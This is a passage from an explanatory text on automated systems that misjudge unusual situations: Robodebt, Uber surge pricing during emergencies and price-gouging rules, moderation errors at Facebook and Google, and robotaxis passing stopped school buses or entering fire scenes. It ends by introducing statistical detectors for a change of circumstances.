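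The argument fits these cases imperfectly. Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with predictions that inform a human decision-maker, who can ignore them. Robodebt's online system often had no such person, and teachers could not overrule Ofqual's formula. Calling a system a policy also doesn't settle who is to blame. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software tends to diffuse responsibility, because nobody seems to have made the decision. Officials who misled colleagues or the Ombudsman would benefit if people blamed an algorithm instead.

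The policy-failure objection is right about responsibility, since people chose both formulas and could have stopped using them, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what went wrong. Because the error was in the formula, honest officials with sound legal authority would still have sent a bill for A$5,200 to the person who worked for half the year, though they would probably have withdrawn it sooner.

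The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed both kinds of failure in its 57 recommendations. One would require departments to attach to new proposals any legal advice on whether the proposals need a change in the law. The Commission also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that business rules and algorithms be published so independent experts can examine them, and that the government consider having a body audit such systems.

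## Why do pricing and content moderation systems misjudge exceptional situations?

Robodebt's formula suited few of the people it was applied to. By contrast, users mostly put up with ride-hailing fares and automated content moderation (software that finds and removes posts that break a platform's rules) on an ordinary day. But both kinds of software can fail badly in rare situations that look ordinary in their data.

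### Fares during the Sydney siege

In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's business district. Police closed the surrounding blocks, offices emptied and many people wanted a ride home. Fares on the ride-hailing app Uber rose to about four times the normal rate, and one user complained of a A$100 minimum, according to Time's *This Is How Uber's 'Surge Pricing' Works*. Another user told reporters they had been quoted A$145 to A$185 for a trip to the airport. That trip usually cost A$40 to A$70, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Uber jacked up prices during Sydney hostage crisis*.

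Uber's surge pricing raises fares in steps when ride requests in an area outnumber the available cars. The higher fares are supposed to attract drivers, who choose their own hours. An evacuation and the end of a concert both produce many requests and few cars, so software that has only those two numbers will price them the same way. The invented pricing system likewise had data on demand but none on emergencies.

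Uber's Sydney staff at first defended the fares, posting on Twitter that they had gone up to bring more drivers to the area. Within an hour, the company offered refunds and free rides out of the district. About a week later, Curran (2014) wrote on Uber's behalf in *An Apology* that surge pricing had come on automatically and that not stopping it immediately "was the wrong decision".

No Uber employee decided to start surge pricing during the hostage crisis, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defended the fares, pointed out. But the employees who defended the fares on Twitter knew why demand was high, and Uber's staff could override the software. On New Year's Eve in 2012, they had cut fares in some American cities from six times the normal rate to three times.

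Five months earlier, Uber had announced limits on surge pricing during emergencies, but only for the United States. The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work* notes that the company didn't apply them in Sydney.

### Caps and the people who apply them

The American policy grew out of complaints about Uber's fares during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its prices during any "abnormal disruption of the market", a phrase from the state's law against price gouging. Such disruptions include severe weather, war and military action (Fortune, 2014).

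Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters* explains the national version of the cap. For each city, Uber takes the preceding two months, leaves out the three non-emergency days with the highest prices, and sets the cap at the highest price among the rest. If fares on the five most expensive days peaked at 4.5, 4, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.7 times the normal rate, the cap would be 2.8. Uber also promised to give the Red Cross its 20% commission on surge trips during disasters.

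Before a blizzard in January 2015, Uber capped its fares at 2.8 times the normal fare in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, according to Fortune (2015). Its competitor Lyft capped fares at double.

Officials can declare an emergency before a forecast blizzard arrives, but the attack at London Bridge in June 2017 came without warning. One Uber user posted a fare of 2.1 times the normal rate. Uber said it had suspended surge pricing as soon as it heard about the attack, at around 10:50 p.m. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) puts that at nearly an hour after the attack began. Uber later made rides from the affected area free. Some users disputed the time, and ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* mentions one who claimed that the higher charges continued past midnight.

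If Uber's account is right, staff knew about the emergency in Sydney and hesitated, whereas in London the software kept raising fares until somebody found out about the emergency there.

Uber's later policy is meant to shorten that delay. A central team watches for emergencies around the clock and caps fares when it finds one, according to Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018). Riders can also report an emergency through the app, and Uber refunds charges from before its staff recognised the crisis. But fares still rise before staff intervene. After a shooting on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, Uber's and Lyft's algorithms raised fares before the companies turned surge pricing off, as Davalos (2022) reported in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*. Refunds don't help people who saw the higher fare and decided to walk.

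New South Wales has since tried to supply the missing information. After a breakdown stopped Sydney's trains, the state and Uber agreed on a direct line between Uber's security centre and the government's transport control centre. The NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* says Uber will limit surge pricing during such disruptions. The transport minister wanted to keep some surge pricing to give drivers a reason to come.

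### The snow shovel survey

A survey that predates ride-hailing by decades is better evidence of a social norm than complaints on Twitter, which don't establish one because angry people post more than contented ones. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had interviewers telephone randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. One question described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15: "The morning after a large snowstorm, the store raises the ..." Respondents could call this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Of 107 people, 82% called it unfair or very unfair.

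Other questions varied the reason for the price and who gained from it.

| What the seller does | Share who call it unfair |
|---|---|
| A grocer pays 30 cents more for lettuce in a local shortage and charges 30 cents more | 21% |
| A grocer has the only Red Delicious apples in town, bought at the usual cost, and charges 25% more | 63% |
| A car dealer charges $200 above list price for a model in short supply | 71% |
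| A dealer who had been selling the same model at $200 below list price ends the discount | 42% |
| A store auctions its last popular doll the week before Christmas | 74% |
| The same auction, with the proceeds going to UNICEF | 21% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that customers feel entitled to the price they are used to and accept that a firm is entitled to its usual profit. Customers therefore think it fair for a firm to pass on a higher cost, but unfair for it to use a shortage to earn more at their expense.

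Respondents also said they would punish a breach. When asked about a store that raised its prices while its competitor was temporarily closed, 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away. A shared judgement that people say they would enforce by shopping elsewhere is close to the textbook definition of a social norm, although respondents only had to state an intention, not act on it.

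The survey covered two Canadian cities more than forty years ago, and the norm may have weakened since. Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, found in an experiment that buyers who were used to high prices were more likely to regard them as fair. Riders who have paid surge fares for years may mind them less on a wet Saturday but may still object to them during an attack.

Uber's emergency cap was lenient by the survey's standard. The shovel price in the survey rose by a third, while a cap of 2.8 times the normal fare allowed an increase of 180%. The formula in effect uses a busy night's fare as the customary price.

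### Do higher fares bring more drivers?

Economists have a serious reply to the shovel example, which is that the number of Uber drivers on the road can grow within the hour. A store has a fixed number of shovels on the morning after a storm, so a higher price mainly changes who gets them. The Cato Institute argued that without surge pricing, fewer drivers might have been willing to take people out of central Sydney. Manhattan Institute's *Limiting Uber's Surge During Juno Makes Bad Situation Worse* made a similar case against the cap on surge pricing in the 2015 blizzard.

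The best-known figures on driver supply come from Uber's own leadership. Bill Gurley, a board member, wrote that Uber's Boston team offered drivers more money at around 1 a.m. on weekends, when many were going home. Within two weeks, the number of drivers on the road at that hour had risen by 70–80%, and unmet requests had fallen by two-thirds. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, said that when staff lowered fares on New Year's Eve in 2012, more people asked for rides, fewer drivers worked, and users opened the app to find no cars.

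Both accounts support the claim that drivers respond to pay, but they describe predictable busy nights. The same pay could attract fewer drivers or more in an emergency. Some drivers will stay away from a gunman at any price, and a police cordon can keep out those who would come, but others might want to help. Fortune (2016), writing about a dispute over surge pricing after a bombing in New York, offered the plausible guess that drivers were unlikely to head towards an active terror scene without a financial incentive.

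Uber's records could settle much of this, particularly the number of drivers working near each incident and the number of people they carried away before and after staff switched surge pricing off. One incident wouldn't be enough, because news of an attack spreads at the same time and also affects drivers. Across many incidents with different delays, a sharp fall in completed trips after each switch-off would support the economists' view. If trips hardly changed, the higher fares were mostly moving money from riders to drivers and Uber.

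Even a large effect on supply would not show that riders should pay for it. Suppose a normal fare is A$50, of which the company keeps 20%, or A$10, and the driver gets A$40. At four times the fare, the company gets A$40 and the driver A$160. The driver's extra A$120 looks like a higher cost, which most of the survey's respondents would let a firm pass on. The company's extra A$30 is profit from the emergency. Donating the commission removes that profit, much as giving the proceeds to UNICEF did in the doll auction, but the rider still pays A$200.

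A company can also set drivers' pay separately from riders' fares. In Sydney, Uber eventually paid drivers while riders travelled free, which kept the incentive for drivers at the company's expense. Economists also argue that high prices reserve scarce cars for the people who want them most, which free rides don't do. But willingness to pay is a poor measure of need when some people fleeing an attack have much more money than others.

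Researchers could test the norm directly with a new survey that applies the shovel question to rides out of a danger zone and tells some respondents that the higher fare doubles the number of cars. If most of those respondents still called the price unfair, companies would be breaking a norm even if the economists were right about supply.

### New York's rules of 2026

On 28 January 2026 New York's attorney general finalised six rules on price gouging. According to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2026), the rules presume that a price increase of more than 10% during an abnormal market disruption is a "gross disparity", which can support a case against the seller. If the seller has more than 30% of the market for an essential product, the rules presume that any increase during the disruption is a violation. Such a seller can rebut the presumption by showing that its profit per sale stayed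 the same or that costs outside its control rose. The Canadian respondents in the 1980s made almost exactly the same exceptions.

A 10% limit is hard to apply to fares that change by the minute, because it isn't obvious which earlier fare to start from. An earlier draft of the rules, described in The National Law Review, proposed using the median price in the week before the emergency as the benchmark for ride-hailing and similar businesses. If the median fare for a trip was $20 and the 10% limit applied to it, a company could charge $22. Under the 2014 formula, a cap of 2.8 times the normal fare would allow $56 if the normal fare was also $20.

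A bill in the state legislature, A8940, is meant to accommodate both sides of the dispute. It would extend price-gouging limits to transport services, but would also let officials ask those services to adjust their prices to draw more transport to a particular area, according to BillTrack50. A public official would weigh supply against affordability, a decision so far left to the company. The bill went to a committee in January 2026.

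A newer dispute is about prices on ordinary days. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found in 2026 that Uber and Lyft charge customers very different prices for the same trip. A cap on prices during emergencies wouldn't prevent that.

### A word with two meanings

Moderation software and other automatic features on social media have the same difficulty with words and pictures. Facebook used to add animated balloons and confetti to posts that contained the word "congratulations". After an earthquake killed at least 347 people on the Indonesian island of Lombok in August 2018, the animations appeared on posts in which Indonesians expressed concern for those affected. The posts used the word *selamat*, which can mean "safe" or "unhurt" but also "congratulations" (Bach, 2018, *Facebook Apologizes for Algorithm Mishap That Threw Balloons and Confetti*). Facebook told NDTV that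 it regretted the "unfortunate context".

The software had matched the word correctly. Whoever added *selamat* to the list of triggers was presumably thinking of weddings and exam results, but the earthquake abruptly changed what people used the word for, which is an example of concept shift.

Facebook could easily have avoided this failure by leaving the feature off for any word with a second, sombre meaning, since leaving out the balloons would do little harm. A platform that looks for nudity or child abuse cannot simply skip ambiguous cases, because missing a real case does harm too.

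### Breast cancer photos removed as nudity

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to identify nudity detected the post, and Facebook's system removed it with no person involved.

Facebook's rules generally banned images of female nipples but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. Facebook set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation. According to the Board's decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the picture. It therefore treated the picture as a violation even though it had detected the nipples correctly.

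The user appealed without success. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had taken up the case and two months after the campaign it was meant for. Facebook argued that the Board should judge only the outcome, not whether a person or a machine had decided. The Board disagreed. It accepted that platforms need automation to find harmful posts, but held that relying on it alone leads them to remove too much.

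Facebook's written rules were part of the problem. The notice to the user cited Instagram's own guidelines, which made exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but didn't mention awareness campaigns. Even a careful human moderator with only those guidelines might have removed the post.

The way developers label training data can make such mistakes more likely. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an experiment with programs that judged whether clothes in photographs broke an office dress code. For one version, people only described what they saw, such as a short skirt, and the researchers counted certain descriptions as violations. For the other, people read the dress code and judged whether each outfit broke it. The version trained on descriptions was harsher. Similarly, people who labelled comments for an online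 forum were more likely to say that a comment contained negative remarks about, for example, religion than that it broke the rule against such remarks.

A nudity classifier resembles the harsher program for judging outfits. It learns to detect a feature, and the platform then treats that feature as a violation. People who directly judged whether an outfit broke the rules could make allowances, but the harsher program never learned from those judgments.

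Moderation systems can misjudge words as well as pictures, though the evidence is sometimes disputed. From 2017, some LGBTQ+ creators said YouTube hid their videos or stopped them from earning money when the titles contained words such as "transgender". YouTube said it improved its filter that year and later denied that such words triggered restrictions.

### Photos for the doctor

Software that read Portuguese text better could have found the decisive fact in the Brazilian case, because it was printed on the picture. Sometimes the picture doesn't contain the decisive fact. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes Mark, a father in San Francisco who photographed his son's genital infection in February 2021. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment, and the doctor used them to prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone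 also backed the photos up to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material.

Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, family photos and phone number. The San Francisco police investigated and concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark appealed to Google twice, the second time with the police report, and Google refused both times. A father in Houston, who had taken photos at a paediatrician's request, also lost his account that week. The police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back.

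Older detection tools avoid most of this problem. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, compares pictures with a database of known abuse images, so it finds only images already identified. Google's tool, from 2018, looks for images that nobody has reported before. It can lead police to children they didn't know were in danger, but it has to classify a new picture by its contents. The *Times* reporter saw Mark's photos and found the flag understandable. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told the paper that it is hard to account for what a photo doesn't show, such as the photographer's intentions.

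The pandemic probably made the tool's task harder. With more appointments by video, more parents had an innocent reason to take such pictures, as Google's head of child safety acknowledged. The same image was then weaker evidence of abuse than it had been in 2019. (In terms of contextual integrity, the pictures were proper for the doctor to receive, and the automatic backup added a recipient the parents hadn't thought about.)

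Human review did not help Mark. The *Times* explains that a Google moderator would have checked the flagged photos against the legal definition before the company reported him. Google said that its reviewers had guidance from paediatricians and had seen no rash or redness in the photos. It also cited a family video that the reviewers considered problematic, and stood by its decision. The moderators had never spoken to the nurse, so they were hardly better placed than the software to judge why Mark had taken the photos.

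Google has good reason to accept some false alarms. In 2021 it filed over 600,000 reports of abuse material, and the American clearinghouse for such reports alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, including the sons of both fathers. Klonick thought most people would accept the trade-off as long as companies had a robust process for clearing the innocent. The two fathers found no such process, even though they had written proof from the police or a doctor.

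### Why appeal figures are not error rates

Successful appeals can overstate or understate how often moderation software is wrong. Suppose a platform's software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 200 of the mistaken removals and win 150. They also appeal 100 of the 9,000 correct removals and win 10. The software's error rate is 10%, but users win about 53% of appeals, and successful appeals make up only 1.6% of removals.

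| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken removals as a share of all removals | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 160 / 300 | 53% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all removals | 160 / 10,000 | 1.6% |

A critic could quote 53% and the platform 1.6%, and both would be accurate figures about appeals, but neither is close to the error rate of 10%. Making appeals easier could change both figures even if the software stayed the same.

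The documented cases show how appeal statistics miss real errors. Mark's two appeals failed, so Google's statistics would count its decisions as correct. The Brazilian user's appeal failed too, and Facebook admitted its mistake only because the Oversight Board had picked the case. Facebook had said that it couldn't always offer appeals during the pandemic, and that human reviewers would not see all the appeals it received. The balloons on the earthquake posts didn't remove anything, so users had no removal to appeal. Appeals against removals also can't be used to count the harmful posts a platform left up.

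The Oversight Board called for both appeals to a human and internal audits of automated removals. Auditing a random sample could give a real error rate for removals because the sample doesn't depend on who complains. But the auditors would need more information than the software had, since people who saw only Mark's photographs might well have upheld the decision again.

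## Why do driverless cars obstruct fire crews and pass stopped school buses?

Driverless taxis in American cities have driven past school buses that were letting children off, and into at least one fire scene. Unlike the nurse's request in Mark's case, which his photographs didn't show, the important facts on the road are often visible. A school bus letting children off displays flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and a burning building gives off smoke. Companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and their filings explain several of these incidents.

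### Perceiving, predicting and planning

A driverless car's software repeats three steps many times a second. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of objects, such as a bus with its red lights on. Prediction estimates what each road user will do next. Planning compares possible paths and picks one based on safety, traffic law and progress towards the destination. When the software can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a person in a remote office.

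An error at any of these steps can send a car past a stopped bus. Perception might miss the lights, prediction might wrongly indicate that the bus is about to leave, or the planner might give something else priority over staying stopped. Better sensors could help if the car missed the lights, but not if it detected them and drove on. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA therefore asks the robotaxi company Waymo for recordings that show the car's planned path next to the predicted paths of other road users.

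### Getting out of the bus's way

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator on board approached a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents as high.

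In a December filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars passed stopped school buses. The cars have features that keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

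The features reflect a good norm, since people think badly of a driver who blocks a bus. But that norm doesn't apply while the bus's stop signal is on, even if the bus is waiting to leave. Waymo's repair changed the planner's ranking, which had put clearing the way above staying put. More accurate predictions would have made the violations rarer, but they wouldn't have changed the ranking that caused them.

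The features had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour. The planner's circumstances changed because another part of the same software began giving it different predictions, while the roads and the law stayed the same.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, which it owned and had already repaired.

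### Violations after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, the district cited 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Writing for NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours.

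The letter also listed five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that its updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars didn't receive them until 17 November. But the district's total reached 20 by 1 December and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were two or three more violations after the test.

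Some of the passes may have had a different cause from the start. Waymo linked 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault it had found, while the district counted 19 violations. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since a violation doesn't always lead to a citation.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the National Transportation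 Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them.

The software apparently had the right rule that morning. It stopped the car and sent a remote worker a question about the one fact that determined whether the car had to keep waiting, and the worker answered incorrectly. Remote assistance is meant as a safeguard, but here it set a correctly stopped car in motion. The November repair changed how the planner ranks two norms, so it could hardly have prevented this error. The board hasn't said why the worker answered "No" and is still determining the probable cause. It is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

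Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and five of them were ordinary passenger cars. Four had gone by before the remote worker replied. Software trained to imitate that traffic would have learned to keep driving. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from at least 10,000 before it installed cameras. Passing a stopped bus still violates a norm as well as the law, and people who do it risk a ticket and the anger of parents.

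In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. NHTSA opened it because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry isn't a finding that the repair failed, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

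### Smoke, cones and closed lanes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police officers and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it can't show how often because it gives no number of incidents. It also doesn't compare driverless cars with human drivers, who get in the way of fire engines too.

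On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. The fire crew had not closed the street off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed, and the crew then put cones across two of the three lanes.

Zoox concluded that its software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. It updated the software on 15 July and filed a recall of 105 vehicles the next day, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). (The company had decided on the recall on 7 July, a day before the regulator's letter.)

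Programmers can give software a rule for traffic cones because a cone is a conventional signal that a lane is closed. Smoke is not a traffic signal, but a human driver who sees a thick bank of it beside a fire engine infers that people may be on foot in the smoke, and stays out. A crew that has just arrived at a fire has more urgent things to do than put out cones, so a car that relies on them is most likely to go wrong in the first few minutes after the crew arrives.

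Cones and signs do not always keep driverless cars out of closed roads either. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with construction under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told a local television station that the car was going at 70 mph and "no one was picking up" when he and his fiancée called for help, according to The Washington Times (2026).

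Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the May incidents to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. Sending a car into a closed lane to avoid a hazard is the same kind of mistake as sending it past a stopped school bus to avoid blocking the bus. The repair improves recognition, changes the priorities, and slows the car when the software detects a possible construction zone. Slowing the car should help whichever explanation is right.

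A separate Waymo recall from May concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The error was in how the software responded to a hazard it had already detected.

| Incident | Reported cause | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The car calculated that it was in a priority vehicle's way and drove on | Not knowing what is expected, set off by a wrong prediction |
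| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker answered that the bus had no active signals | Not seeing, by a person |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise closure signs | Not seeing |
| Flooded lanes, recall of May 2026 | The car detected the water and slowed but did not stop | Not knowing what is expected |
| Bay Area freeways, May 2026 | The cars missed the construction zone or ranked other hazards above it | Either or both |
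| Fire scene, 20 June 2026 | The software did not detect and respond to heavy smoke | Probably not seeing |

The classification is rough, because the companies wrote most of these explanations themselves and kept them short. Still, the two kinds of failure need different fixes. Most people would probably forgive a human driver who got lost in smoke, braked, and backed out when told to, but they would be much harder on one who waited at a school bus's stop arm for a few seconds and then drove past the children.

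### What the crash rate leaves out

When CBS News asked about the school bus investigation in December 2025, Waymo cited its overall safety record, saying its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. None of the school bus incidents involved a collision. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*.

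There was a serious reason not to keep Waymo's cars off Austin's roads for the eight hours a day that the school district wanted. People would have made some of those trips with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses. However, in January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately.

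But a crash rate counts only crashes, so it omits cases where a car passes a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone or stops in front of a fire engine. If someone dies because the engine arrived late, the death won't appear in the car's safety record.

Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes and block responders 5 times, while a driverless fleet would have 20 injury crashes and block responders 50 times. The fleet would prevent 80 injury crashes and cause 45 extra obstructions. To cancel the benefit, each extra obstruction would have to do as much harm, on average, as about 1.8 injury crashes (80/45). Many obstructions delay a fire crew by only a few seconds, so the fleet could easily be better for public safety overall.

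Even so, fire crews would have good reason to object. They expect every driver to give way, and a spotless record doesn't excuse a driver who blocks an ambulance. NHTSA notes in its letter that human drivers who obstruct responders face fines and even jail. A company can also make its cars block fewer fire engines without accepting more crashes. The low crash rate is a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road, but it gives little reason not to make the company fix the cars' behavior around emergencies.

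To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at school buses, we would need to know how often each encounters a stopped bus. Austin's 7,000 illegal passes a year come to very roughly 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars had 24 by the middle of this school year, or about 0.7% as many. They did better than human drivers if they accounted for more than about 0.7% of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin, and worse if they accounted for less. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

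An average over past miles is also a poor guide to how the latest software drives. The school bus fault came with a single release, which Waymo installed across its fleet within weeks, whereas human drivers don't all develop the same fault at the same time.

Many driverless cars can stop at once, which human drivers don't usually do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, about 1,500 Waymo cars reportedly stalled, and responders who tried to contact driverless car companies faced delays of up to 53 minutes. Those figures come from a press release by Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, which supports a bill to regulate such companies. Crash rates per mile don't measure the disruption caused by stalled cars.

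### Rare for a driver, routine for a fleet

In engineering, an "edge case" is an unusual situation at the limit of what a system's designers planned for. In its letter, NHTSA rejects the term for emergency scenes, which it says are neither rare nor extreme. It calls a car's inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system falls short of what its job requires.

Emergency scenes are rare for an individual driver but common for a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a car encounters an active emergency scene once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter one a year. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, would encounter 200 a week. The company would have thousands of examples within months, so it would have far less excuse than a new driver for being unprepared.

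The companies could fairly argue that no two emergencies are alike. Zoox reviewed its records and found only one event like the one on 20 June, when smoke hid the scene and there were no cones. One known event doesn't establish a low failure rate, though, unless we also know how many smoke-filled streets Zoox's cars handled correctly. People can always imagine a stranger combination, just as McCarthy's critics could always think of another reason why the rowboat wouldn't cross. A car's failure to recognize a bizarre scene is excusable if the car slows down, keeps clear and gets help quickly. None of those responses requires the software to identify the emergency exactly.

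NHTSA has the stronger argument because of how companies choose where their cars drive. A driverless car has an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to operate, which may include a map, hours of the day and types of weather. A company can leave freeways out of that domain or route its cars around scheduled construction, but it can't exclude fires in advance because they can happen on any street. A company that sells driverless rides across a city is therefore also responsible for how its cars respond to emergencies there.

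### Fines after thirty minutes

Regulators have begun to write fire crews' expectations into law. Texas adopted a licensing requirement, emergency response plans and stronger oversight for driverless fleets in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July a San Francisco supervisor called for fines on companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

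California already requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message telling the company which area its cars must leave or avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. The message can provide information that the cars may be unable to perceive, but only after someone sends it. The Zoox car reached the fire before the crew had put out cones, so a message might well have come too late.

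A new California law, SB 1246, goes further. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to send a local technician immediately after a crash or at an emergency official's request, and tell the affected local authorities where their cars are if a whole fleet fails. They will also need enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they expect to need at once, a requirement well suited to events like the San Francisco power cut. They must give the state data on obstructions and response times every quarter, and the state will publish summaries. These reports could eventually supply the counts missing from NHTSA's letter.

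Federal rules are further off. In July, NHTSA told developers that it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It also announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had started work on performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

The penalties in SB 1246 are mild compared with what a human driver risks. A violation isn't a crime, though a city or county can sue. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that fines of up to $10,000 apply when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That is a very long time at a fire. Cortese's office supports the bill by citing incidents that include a driverless car stranded near a burning field outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the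 car and move it, so its operator might have escaped the fine under the new law.

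## How can a change of circumstances be detected in a running system?

In most of the cases so far, people discovered the problem by seeing its results. Nurses at Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts, and cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the cars that drove past. A system's operator can sometimes find out earlier with a shift detector, a statistical test that compares recent data with reference data and raises an alarm when they differ.

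Checking directly whether recent decisions were right would be better, but the outcomes often arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a bank that learns only months after making a loan that the borrower has defaulted. A shift detector needs only the system's inputs or outputs, which the operator has immediately.

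### From raw data to an alarm

The operator starts by choosing reference data, usually from a period when the system worked acceptably. This choice affects which changes the detector can find. A hospital that compares January with July will get an alarm about winter flu. If it compares each week with the one before, it may miss a slow change, because consecutive weeks differ little.

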